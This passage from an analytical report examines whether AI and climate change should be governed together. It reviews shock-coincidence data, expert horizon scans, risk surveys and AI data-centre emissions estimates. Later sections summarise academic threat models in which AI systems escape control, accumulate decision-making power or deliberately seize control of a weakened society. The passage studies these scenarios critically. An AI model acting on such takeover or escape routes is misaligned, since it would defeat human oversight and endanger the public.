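| Geophysical | Earthquakes, volcanic activity |
| Ecological | Sudden falls in food production, outbreaks of disease |
| Economic | Banking, currency and government debt crises |
| Technological | Industrial accidents, plane crashes, oil spills |
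| Conflict | Armed conflicts, terrorist attacks |

Some of these events were small. The main disaster database includes any event that killed at least 10 people or affected at least 100.

To measure how often shocks coincide, Delannoy and colleagues counted every pair that struck the same country in the same year. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in 1991 would contribute three pairs. Co-occurrence rose worldwide between 1970 and 2000, and fastest in Asia. After 2000 it fell in most regions and stayed roughly level in the Middle East and Africa. They point out that this contradicts a common assumption in writing about the polycrisis, that shocks have steadily become more numerous and more likely to coincide.

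The earlier rise is also uncertain, because record-keeping improved over the period and a count of pairs is very sensitive to how many shocks are recorded. If officials in one country recorded three kinds of shock in 1975 and six in 2000, the number of shocks would double, but the number of pairs would rise from 3 to 15. If the other three kinds also occurred in 1975 but nobody recorded them, better record-keeping would account for the whole increase. The team believes that more systematic reporting after 2000 may explain why the trend changed. The real tendency of shocks to coincide may therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same since 1970.

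Even a perfect count would not show that one shock causes another. If a country has floods in six years out of ten and terrorist attacks in five, the two will coincide in about three years out of ten by chance. Terrorist attacks appear in all three of the study's most frequent pairs, and they are by far the most frequent kind of event in the data. Without them, the most common pair is floods and currency crises. Most floods don't bring down a currency, though a catastrophic one might conceivably do so if the currency is already weak. Delannoy and colleagues say plainly that the pairs show only that two events happened in the same country and year.

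To better judge whether one shock caused another, researchers would need to compare the pairs with what chance predicts, check which shock came first, and trace the steps between them. They would also need to know how severe each shock was, but the team left out deaths and costs because the sources recorded them too inconsistently. As a result, a minor flood counts as much as one that drowned thousands. The data end in 2019, just before the pandemic and the war that made the word "polycrisis" popular, and don't include migration, social unrest or trade conflicts.

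The study also counts shocks, whereas the Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) again recommends tracking stresses. A shock is close to what Lawrence calls a trigger. Delannoy and colleagues left slow changes for later work. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), Delannoy says researchers "are now able to track" the polycrisis. His data track coinciding shocks, which is a useful start but well short of tracking a polycrisis.

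The data do support the critics who think the polycrisis is new mainly to rich countries. Most economic shocks happened in the Middle East and Africa, while rich OECD countries seem to have had hardly any until the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Delannoy and colleagues themselves complain that much of the literature looks at the world as a whole, or at Europe and North America, and misses these differences.

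### Links between abrupt changes in nature

Ecologists have better evidence about how one abrupt change could lead to another. *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales* (Rocha, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) examined 30 kinds of regime shift. A regime shift is a large, sudden and lasting change in how a natural system works, such as when a clear lake turns murky and stays that way.

They described each regime shift as a network of causes and effects, and included a causal arrow only if at least one published paper gave some evidence for it. They then compared the networks in pairs, looking for domino effects, feedbacks and shared causes. A domino effect was possible if an effect of one shift was also a cause of another. For example, a rainforest that becomes savanna puts less moisture into the air, which could help dry out land downwind. A hidden feedback required a chain of arrows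 from one shift to the other and back again.

Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 regime shifts, 45%, or nearly 200, had at least one plausible connection. Shared causes were more common in lakes, rivers and seas, while hidden feedbacks were more common on land and in large parts of the Earth system such as ice sheets. In a statistical model, the features that made a connection more likely differed between the types of connection.

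This is much more careful than linking changes by intuition, and it supports the idea that officials should not study such changes in isolation. But a plausible connection means only that one change could affect another. Rocha and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or how much damage it does. The effect may be large in some of those 200 pairs and undetectable in others. More than half of all possible pairs had no connection, even though all 30 shifts take place in nature, where water, air and living things constantly move between systems. There is no reason to assume that the figure would be similar for food, finance and computing, and the study doesn't cover AI.

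### What experts think is connected

For AI, most of the evidence is expert judgement. The most relevant example is a horizon scan that an international group of researchers published in *One Earth* in November 2026. In a horizon scan, experts look for emerging or neglected problems. The researchers looked for anything that could contribute to a catastrophe, which they defined roughly as the death of a quarter of humanity or severe disruption to systems such as food, energy and government.

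A participant's account, *What could go wrong?*, describes the method. Thirty-two scientists proposed issues that they thought were flying under the radar, which produced a list of 96. They then kept the 15 that most of them considered most important. Cremades (2026), one of the authors, gives the final ranking:

1. AI in nuclear weapons systems
2. States without the capacity to govern well
3. Cascading failures of the food system that lead to famine
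4. Displacement caused by climate change
5. Uncertainty about how much carbon the ocean will keep absorbing
6. A declining ability to work out what is true
7. Surveillance states with much better technology
8. AI in a bioengineering arms race
9. The collapse of truth in the age of AI
10. Collisions between objects in orbit
11. Collapse of trade networks after the loss of key hubs
12. Political radicalisation driven by ecological damage
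13. Extreme heat over large areas
14. Autonomous weapons without enough oversight
15. Sudden warming if countries start cooling the planet artificially and then stop

Of the fifteen issues, Cremades counts five that centre on AI and six that centre on climate change, but none that is a link between the two. The group's map connects issues through shared categories. For example, extreme heat and the loss of a trading hub both connect to food security because both affect food supplies. Such a map helps people notice where harms could accumulate, but it cannot show that extreme heat makes the loss of a trading hub more likely, or how much worse the two would be together.

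The ranking also has limits. The group looked for neglected issues, so it could have left out dangers that were already well known. The experts did the scan in 2024, before AI agents had attacked a company on their own. Cremades notes that several of the items have since made headlines, including record heat and the closure of shipping routes, but with fifteen topics this broad, at least one was likely to.

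Cremades concludes from the shared causes that governments should strengthen protections against many risks at once, such as competent states and a resilient food supply. This advice is sensible, but following it doesn't require a joint institution. He lists AI governance as one of those protections in its own right.

*What could go wrong?* also describes a 2023 report for the UN's disaster risk office, which drew on a survey of experts about 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Neither climate change nor AI is among the ten. The report treats climate change as amplifying many hazards, and AI as a transformative process that could affect many others. This fits the idea of two pressures on the same systems fairly well, although it is again a judgement about how risks connect rather than a measurement.

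### Surveys of perceived risk

The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people across 155 countries about 28 risks for its 2026 Global Risk Report. Respondents considered a lack of action on climate change the most important risk. Concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, including concern that they would concentrate power, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year. They also saw joint action between governments as the most effective response to global risks. This doesn't show that climate change and AI should be governed together, because governments can act jointly on each risk in a separate treaty.

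The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts. Of these, 18% chose economic confrontation between states as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026, and 14% chose armed conflict. Respondents picked inequality as the most interconnected risk for the second year in a row, followed closely by an economic downturn, according to MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026*. Environmental risks fell in the short-term rankings.

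Both surveys are good evidence of what influential people worry about, but much weaker evidence of how large the risks are. In the UN survey, biological risks and new pandemics fell further in importance than any other risk, six years after Covid-19. Pandemics have probably not become much less dangerous in that time, but people's attention has moved to other things.

The links between risks are even harder to learn from a survey. Suppose 1,000 respondents each mark the connections they believe in. Eight hundred mark a line from risk A to risk B, though A makes B only 1% more likely. Only fifty mark a line from risk C to risk D, though C doubles the probability of D. If a line's thickness is proportional to its votes, the trivial link will look sixteen times as strong as the dangerous one. The map shows how many respondents believe a link exists, but they weren't asked how strong it is, and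 most couldn't have answered.

People also link broad risks to more other risks, because it is easy to think of some way inequality affects almost anything, while a collision between satellites has fewer obvious connections. *What could go wrong?* reports that researchers compiled 153 potential crises from more than 1,700 documents. Those crises make 11,628 possible pairs, too many for anyone to study them all.

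The surveys are also less independent than their number suggests. An earlier edition of the *UN Global Risk Report* based its choice of risks partly on a review of more than 40 existing risk reports. If experts read one another's reports and then answer one another's surveys, a connection between risks can become familiar without anyone having tested it.

### Measuring a link between climate change and AI

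None of these datasets measures a link between climate change and AI. In Delannoy's, climatic and technological shocks are among the pairs that coincide most often, but "technological" there means train crashes, gas leaks and collapsed buildings. The finding could easily be misquoted as evidence about AI.

The main obstacle is that thousands of climate disasters have occurred, but no AI disaster on a comparable scale. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published estimates for 17 threats that it called interconnected. It estimated that malicious uses of AI could cause the loss of 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, about as many as obesity. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the obesity figure is based on far more data, while the AI figure is theoretical. The forecasters the commission consulted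 also disagreed widely. If the size of the AI risk is this uncertain, an estimate of how much warming adds to it would be little more than a guess.

Researchers could run smaller studies to check whether fake images and AI-assisted fraud increase after floods and storms, or whether attackers deliberately target electricity grids during heatwaves. A positive result would show that a particular link exists and roughly how strong it is, which none of the maps can do. Researchers can already measure some of AI's effects on the climate, starting with the electricity that data centres use.

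## How AI makes climate change better or worse

The most direct link between AI and climate change is the electricity that data centres use. They consumed about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity use, which was 28,200 TWh in 2025 and should reach 33,600 TWh by 2030, according to the IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

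Many data centres mostly stream films or store company records. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres is growing much faster. It rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that all data centres together will use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). AI data centres alone could need an extra 350 TWh a year, which is more than Great Britain uses (Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent*). If tripling adds 350 TWh, they use roughly 175 TWh now, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. This estimate is rough because it combines two IEA reports and companies disclose too little for anyone to check it closely.

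By 2030, data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity and account for about a tenth of the growth in demand. Their share of the growth is larger in a few places, such as the United States, where they should account for about half of it this decade. Supply problems could slow the expansion of data centres. Those planned in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and memory chips are scarce.

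IEA staff wrote in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that electricity for data centres was causing about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The IEA now expects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. The RiEnergia figure for the case where AI spreads fastest was 500 million. These are large amounts for one industry, but they add very little to warming. The IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so ten years at 350 million tonnes would add less than two thousandths of a degree.

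### From electricity to emissions

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year round would cause about 6,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year on Sweden's grid, which emits about 7 grams per kilowatt-hour. The same data centre doing the same work would cause about 485,000 tonnes a year on Poland's grid, which emits 554 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Averages like these can mislead, because new demand doesn't draw equally on every power station. Wind and solar farms already run whenever the weather allows, since their fuel is free, and nuclear plants mostly run at full capacity. When a data centre switches on, the grid operator usually has to turn up a gas or coal plant with spare capacity. Over several years the demand may also lead to new wind farms or reactors, and technology companies already buy a lot of renewable power. But data centres run day and night, and the IEA expects gas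 to suit them better than wind or solar in many places, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025).

The *World Energy Outlook* projects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, up from 40% in early 2025, while coal will supply about half in China and renewables nearly 70% in the European Union (Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*). Overall, data-centre emissions would rise 70% by 2030. Electricity use would double over the same period, so each unit of power would be slightly cleaner, but not by enough to stop total emissions from rising.

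In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimated the emissions of AI data centres site by site. They located 9,946 data centres and used public records to judge which ones were for AI, looking for features such as liquid cooling and tightly packed servers. They then matched each site to the emissions of its local grid. They estimate that AI data centres emitted about 20 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 69 million in 2030 under current policies. Under those policies, emissions would rise in all but six places, which together have less than 3% of the planned capacity. If the world's grids followed a path to net zero by 2050, the 2030 total would still be 48 million tonnes.

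These totals are probably too low. The team could seldom tell from the records what a data centre was for, so it may have missed some AI sites, and it left out the emissions from making chips and buildings. The trend is more useful than the totals because it shows that cleaner grids alone would offset less than a third of the 2030 emissions.

Some data centres no longer rely on the grid. A new power line can take four to eight years to build in a rich country, whereas a gas turbine takes weeks to install once it arrives. Developers in the United States are therefore planning on-site gas plants, and a cleaner public grid will not reduce those plants' emissions. Xie and colleagues find that, in a net-zero scenario, on-site plants in the United States add more emissions than all the AI data centres in other countries produce.

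Nobody knows how many of these plants will be built. Developers are planning about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants for American data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030. The two figures may not count the same plants, but developers will probably abandon many of their plans. Turbines are in short supply, and a site without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Satellite images suggest about a fifth of the American on-site projects have started clearing land or building.

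Coal plants that stay open past their planned closing dates emit roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of power as gas plants. American coal use rose in 2025, partly because gas was expensive and partly because the Trump administration pushed to delay closures to meet demand from data centres, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Coal use should start falling again if the planned closures go ahead. The IEA expects global power-sector emissions to stay roughly flat to 2030, because renewables are growing about as fast as demand. On that forecast, data centres are delaying a fall in emissions more than causing a rise.

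### Local opposition

People have protested against data centres in the United States, Europe, Asia and Africa, mainly over electricity, water and changes to the landscape, according to Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026, in Russian). In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 ballot measures on data centres and went against the data centres on 46 of them, according to a columnist in The National. The column doesn't describe the measures, so it is unclear how many were outright bans and how many concerned taxes or water.

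Some national politicians are moving the other way. In the same month, 14 Democrats in Congress joined Republicans to advance a bill that would limit environmental reviews for both data centres and fossil fuel projects.

Local restrictions on data centres are an unreliable way to cut emissions. A company that can't build in one county will usually try another, and the effect on the climate depends on where the data centre ends up. If a town with hydropower turns it away and a town with a coal plant accepts it, emissions rise. The voters were mostly worried about water and power bills. According to the same column, Democratic candidates benefited from discontent over data centres and energy prices but said little about climate change.

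### What AI could save

AI can also help people burn less fuel. It can forecast wind and sunshine, spot methane leaks, and adjust heating or a cement kiln minute by minute. Companies often claim that AI could cut the world's emissions by 5–10%. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces this figure to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and gave no detailed calculation. Success in those projects wouldn't show that AI could achieve similar results worldwide, where many cuts depend on political and social change.

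The IEA's estimate has a better basis. If companies and households widely adopted existing AI applications, they could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, according to the trade magazine OGN. The agency describes a similar estimate as about 5% of energy-related emissions. That would be far more than data centres emit but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). In its newer report, the agency estimates the energy saving from well-documented uses at over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption.

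The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, and his co-authors estimate in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035 across three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. For each, they looked at how quickly low-carbon products were likely to spread, then estimated how much AI could speed this up, for example by getting more power out of wind and solar farms or by helping food companies develop better substitutes for meat. Electricity accounts for about 1.8 billion tonnes of the cut, cars for 0.5 to 0.6 billion, and meat and dairy for 0.9 to 3 billion.

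Nearly all of the width of that range therefore comes from food. The upper figure depends less on what AI can do than on whether a great many people replace beef with something else. They may well do so if the substitutes become cheap and tasty, but nobody can predict that from an adoption curve. The estimate is of how much AI could help if people used it well, and isn't a forecast of how likely they are to do that.

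Adoption of these applications has been slow. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that nothing yet ensures their widespread use, and that without it their effect could be marginal. The 2026 report found little improvement. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow adoption with the spending of five technology companies, which together invest more in data centres than the world invests in oil and gas production.

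AI has produced some results on a smaller scale. In 2019 Google's DeepMind reported that predicting wind power 36 hours ahead had made the output of some American wind farms about 20% more valuable, because the operators could promise deliveries in advance. This makes wind farms a better investment but doesn't necessarily reduce carbon emissions. On electricity grids, OGN reports, AI that detects faults and manages the flow of power could free up capacity on existing lines. In materials research, DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals in 2023, some of which might one day make better batteries or solar cells. Other laboratories had already made several hundred of them independently, but turning a crystal into a product takes much more work. AI weather models such as GraphCast help people prepare for storms, which reduces the damage from climate change but not the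 emissions.

Most of these tools are fairly small, specialised programs. A system that tunes a cement kiln doesn't need the huge data centres that companies are building for chatbots and AI agents, so it is misleading to defend chatbots and agents by citing the savings from specialised tools. A country could restrict giant data centres and still get most of the savings that the IEA describes. The argument is weaker for materials research, where large models may prove useful.

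### Faster growth

Stern's and the IEA's savings estimates leave out the possibility that AI makes the whole economy grow faster. People who earn more tend to buy more flights, larger homes and more goods, all of which take energy.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a simple and much-used model of the world economy and the climate. In their version, AI makes workers and machines more productive and takes over some tasks. It also uses carbon-intensive equipment, helps the rest of the economy emit less, and reduces the damage from warming. They ran the model for two futures with weak climate policy:

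| In 2100 | Without AI | AI matters about as much as computers and the internet did | AI brings a new industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions a year, in billion tonnes of CO2 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming due to AI | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |

In the milder future, economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. AI's savings offset only part of this. To cancel the rest, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 28%, or by 90% in the industrial-revolution case.

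The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The model assumes an average carbon price of only $6 a tonne in 2020, rising 2.5% a year, and about 3.4 °C of warming by 2100 even without AI. That warming is near the top of the 1.9–3.7 °C range that the columnist in The National gives for current policies, and well above Halstead's central estimate of 2.7 °C. The 9.9 billion tonnes from computing is almost thirty times the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2035. To emit that much, data centres would have to grow enormously and still run largely on fossil fuels in 2100, when solar power may well be cheaper than today.

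The IEA finds a smaller effect over a shorter period. It estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Most of that growth would be in rich countries and in office work, which uses less energy per dollar than steelmaking. If energy emissions are about 30 billion tonnes in 2035 and rise in proportion to demand, the growth would add 0.3 to 1.2 billion tonnes, which could be several times what data centres emit. This estimate is probably somewhat high because rich countries tend to have cleaner energy, but it suggests that counting only data centres may leave out the larger effect.

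### Rebound, oil and disinformation

Rebound occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier to use, so people use more of it. Self-driving cars are an example. In *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should design AI with the planet's limits in mind, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) cites research in which automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But people who can read or sleep on the way to work may accept a longer commute, and cars drive around empty between passengers. Estimates of the extra travel range from 2% to 47%.

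If self-driving cars emit 21% less carbon per kilometre, the saving disappears once people travel about 27% further. Emissions would fall by 19% if travel grew by 2%, but rise by 16% if it grew by 47%. When researchers include emissions from manufacturing and roads, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones.

AI shows the same pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Total consumption still rose because the number of users tripled in a year and companies introduced video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Some of this growth is not rebound, since many of the new uses would have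 been attractive even without the efficiency gains. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of rebound across all uses of AI.

AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper to extract. When ExxonMobil announced in 2019 that it would use Microsoft's cloud and machine-learning tools in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, the companies said this could support up to 50,000 extra barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The deal's net effect could be much smaller, because some of the oil would only have replaced oil from elsewhere and the same kind of software can find methane leaks. There is no reliable estimate for the whole industry, but the effect could be large if cheaper oil kept petrol cars competitive with electric cars for longer.

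The effect of climate disinformation on emissions is even harder to measure. Cheap fabricated articles and videos could make people doubt the science or believe that a wind farm will poison their water, and recommendation systems could then spread them. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter in which the ranking algorithm amplified emotional and hostile posts, including political posts that users didn't prefer. On the other hand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. AI could presumably also persuade people to adopt false beliefs.

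AI-driven disinformation would affect emissions by delaying climate policy, and the effect might be large. If it delayed a law that would cut emissions by a billion tonnes a year, each year of delay would do as much harm as nearly three years of data-centre emissions at the level expected in 2035. But people opposed climate laws long before AI, and no one has shown how much AI has added to that opposition.

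### Gains and losses together

The table gives the main estimates in million tonnes of CO2 or CO2-equivalent a year. A plus sign means more emissions.

| Effect of AI | Amount | Year | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres, including those not used for AI | +350 | 2035 | Projection by the IEA |
| Electricity for AI data centres only | +48 to +69 | 2030 | Projection by Xie and colleagues, already part of the row above in principle |
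| Faster economic growth | +300 to +1,200 | 2035 | Rough calculation from the IEA's range for energy demand |
| Cheaper oil | Up to +8 for one deal | 2025 | Company announcement |
| Wide use of existing AI applications | −1,400 | 2035 | Potential, from the IEA |
| Faster change in electricity, food and cars | −3,200 to −5,400 | 2035 | Potential, from Stern and his co-authors |
| Rebound | Unknown | | Figures for single products only |
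| Disinformation | Unknown | | No estimate |

The two savings figures overlap, so adding them together would count some savings twice. The losses are mostly projections of what companies are already doing, while the savings assume things go well.

If data centres were the only source of added emissions, people would need to achieve a quarter of the IEA's potential savings for AI to reduce emissions overall. Including growth at the low end of its range raises that share to about 46%, and at the high end even the full 1.4 billion tonnes would not be enough. With Stern's lower estimate of the savings, the share would be between 20% and 48%, depending on growth. Given how slowly energy companies are adopting AI, it seems more likely than not that AI will slightly raise emissions over the next ten years, but this is not a confident judgement, and researchers disagree. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*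 (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025), a report partly funded by Google DeepMind, calls the long-term effect contested and notes that studies which find a benefit tend to assume supportive climate policies.

Climate policy could change whether AI helps or harms the climate more easily than better AI could. Where a government caps emissions from power stations, as the European Union does, a new data centre mainly raises the price of permits for everyone else, and total emissions rise little or not at all. In the model of Ye and colleagues, the climate damage from AI cancels about a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains if climate policy stays weak, but less than 4% under the best carbon tax. The tax also increases investment in AI in the long run, because AI is more productive in an economy with less climate damage. A country therefore doesn't have to choose between AI and climate policy,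 although some companies might, such as one that has already ordered a gas turbine.

### Ordinary energy policy, or something new?

Electricity regulators have dealt with large, demanding customers such as aluminium smelters for a century. Like data centres, smelters run day and night and need their own substations, and their owners threaten to move abroad when electricity bills rise. Regulators can make a data centre pay for the power lines it needs, connect it sooner if it agrees to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and require permits for its gas turbines. The IEA recommends measures much like the first two, along with better planning and more disclosure by technology companies. A carbon price would cover data centres, smelters and air conditioners without requiring officials to know which of a site's computers were running AI.

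This approach would also deal with most of the growth effect. If AI makes people richer and they fly more, the remedy is to tax flying or cut its emissions. An AI regulator could do little about the extra flying except hold back AI's benefits, and a council responsible for both problems would end up using the taxes and standards that climate officials already have.

Unlike smelters, data centres can be built faster than power lines, and their future electricity demand depends on how capable and popular AI becomes, which energy planners are poorly placed to predict. Officials who follow AI development could help. For example, they might have warned planners earlier that agents would use far more electricity than chatbots. A regular exchange of forecasts would be enough, and a joint working group could manage it.

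Rivalry is a more serious difference. Governments that see AI as a contest for power may sacrifice climate rules to win it, as the American delays to coal closures suggest. An agreement to slow the race could ease that pressure, but its purpose would be to govern AI, and lower emissions would be a side effect. Two-thirds of the AI capacity that Xie and colleagues identified is in the United States, so American decisions about gas plants and power lines will probably matter more in the next few years than any new international body.

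International rules may still be useful if strict emissions rules in some countries drive data centres to countries with laxer ones. A country can tax imported steel or cement at the border for the carbon emitted in making it. Taxing the emissions from a chatbot run on another continent would be harder, because its answers don't pass through customs and the company may not disclose where it ran the model. Climate and trade officials would have to agree on how companies should measure and report those emissions, but they could do so without regulating how companies train AI models or test them for danger.

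## Whether each risk weakens the ability to handle the other

Harm from either climate change or AI could leave governments less able to handle the other. A country recovering from a cyberattack on its banks might put off work on its flood defences, and a country paying for repeated floods might not hire people who can test AI systems. If both effects are strong, the two risks form a feedback loop. The case for governing them together depends on this link more than on any other. It would also be harder to manage than the warming caused by data centres, which is small and which ordinary energy policy can mostly deal with.

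### How AI could wear a society down

The fullest argument in one direction comes from an Oxford philosopher. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. The harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

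The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. They all come from AI, so he uses "polycrisis" more narrowly than the Cascade Institute, whose definition requires crises in several global systems. In practice, though, the harms would soon reach health care, finance and politics.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Bales defends it with a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to problems of any kind. He prefers this to arguing for each pair of harms separately, for example that inequality might leave people alienated and therefore easier to fool with disinformation. He describes four ways that harms could reduce this capacity.

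The first is a broken social contract. If AI destroys jobs and widens inequality, more people will try to join the elite, many will fail, and some of those will try to overthrow the elite with the support of a resentful public. Bales takes this pattern from historical work by Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Capacity can also run out. In Britain, Covid-19 took up so much money and staff that hospitals at times had little room for other patients, and frequent AI-enabled attacks could overstretch police forces or engineers in the same way. People who live through repeated disasters may also stop trying.

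The other two concern who notices a problem and whether people can agree on it. Rich people can use private hospitals and live in gated communities, so those with the most power to act may feel the harm least. If disinformation spreads while society is changing quickly, people may believe false claims, distrust true ones, and never agree on what needs fixing.

From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. First, a few governments or companies could use AI to take and keep power that weakened institutions can't challenge. Second, people could hand decisions to AI systems one by one, because anyone who refuses loses out to competitors, until nobody is in charge. Those systems might pursue easily measured targets such as GDP, which Bales says could lead to, for example, a heavily polluting industrial policy. Third, AI systems could seize control deliberately. This would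 take less capability and less desire for power in a society that was already falling apart, which partly answers sceptics who doubt that an AI would have enough of both.

### What the model assumes

Bales claims only that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without predicting that it will, and he gives no probability for any step. He also assumes, without argument, that no single actor comes to dominate the world early on, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an agent with unlimited goals, such as one that would conquer the world to make more paperclips. These assumptions apply to the start of the scenario, so they can stop holding later.

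When he finished the paper in February 2025, he could still call language models' hacking abilities rudimentary. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes his first claim easier to believe.

The second claim is less certain than it looks, because Bales deliberately considers only how things could go wrong. He accepts that AI might make governments more capable, and that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he sets both possibilities aside. That is reasonable when studying worst cases, but it means the model does not show whether AI will weaken governments on balance.

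### From AI harms to climate policy

Bales leaves AI's climate impacts out of his list of harms, but he notes that a society with less capacity would be more vulnerable to other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. His argument extends easily to climate change, since a society less able to respond to catastrophes in general should also be less able to respond to warming.

The best evidence for that step concerns the social contract. In late 2018, the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut emissions. People who felt they were paying for a policy made by and for the better-off protested for weeks, and the government cancelled the increase. AI wasn't involved, but the episode shows how resentment over inequality can defeat a climate measure. If AI made millions of people poorer, carbon taxes would probably be among the first policies governments dropped.

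Climate policy is also unusually vulnerable to bad information, because it has to survive many elections before most of its benefits appear. Even without AI, elites insulated from climate harm are already a problem for climate policy, since people with money can buy air conditioning or move away from the coast.

But some climate action no longer needs a very capable state. Households and companies buy solar panels because they are cheap, and would keep buying them under a fairly weak government. A loss of state capacity would do more damage to work that only governments can organise, such as sea walls, drought relief, new power lines and aid to poorer countries. So Bales's mechanism would most likely make people suffer more from a given amount of warming. Its effect on the amount of warming itself would be smaller and less certain.

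Nobody has measured whether either risk weakens the ability to handle the other. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic papers and sorts the dangers they describe into 13 categories, including environmental harm and failures of governance. It doesn't judge whether the papers' claims are plausible, and a list of categories can't show how much one danger worsens another.

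### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

How much these effects matter depends on which kind of AI catastrophe people expect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a superintelligent system that escapes control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind resembles the Cascade Institute's model of stress and trigger, with AI as the source of both.

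Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, hardly anyone can tell real documents from fake ones, governments watch everybody, and criminals can hack household appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, fabricated stories turn people against one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars that no one can stop.

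Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a collapse could spread, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, and nearly every country recovered from Covid-19.

She compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total. She is comparing how the two problems build up, and doesn't argue that either causes the other. Her scenario includes no droughts or floods. Adding some would be easy and would presumably make the collapse more likely, but the result would be another story about what might happen.

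Kasirzadeh's advice on institutions is more useful here. She recommends central control of decisive risks, modelled on the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. She recommends handling accumulative risks through a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Climate change is far more likely to contribute to accumulative risks, because a superintelligent system that could take over the world would have little need of climate damage to do so. So the AI risks most entangled with climate change are the ones for which she thinks separate bodies in close contact would work best. She would combine the two arrangements, but her central body would oversee advanced AI and have no obvious reason to deal with emissions.

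### What warming does to governments

The argument in the other direction is that climate damage eventually leads to worse decisions about AI. The early steps in this chain are well supported by evidence, although the numbers are often disputed.

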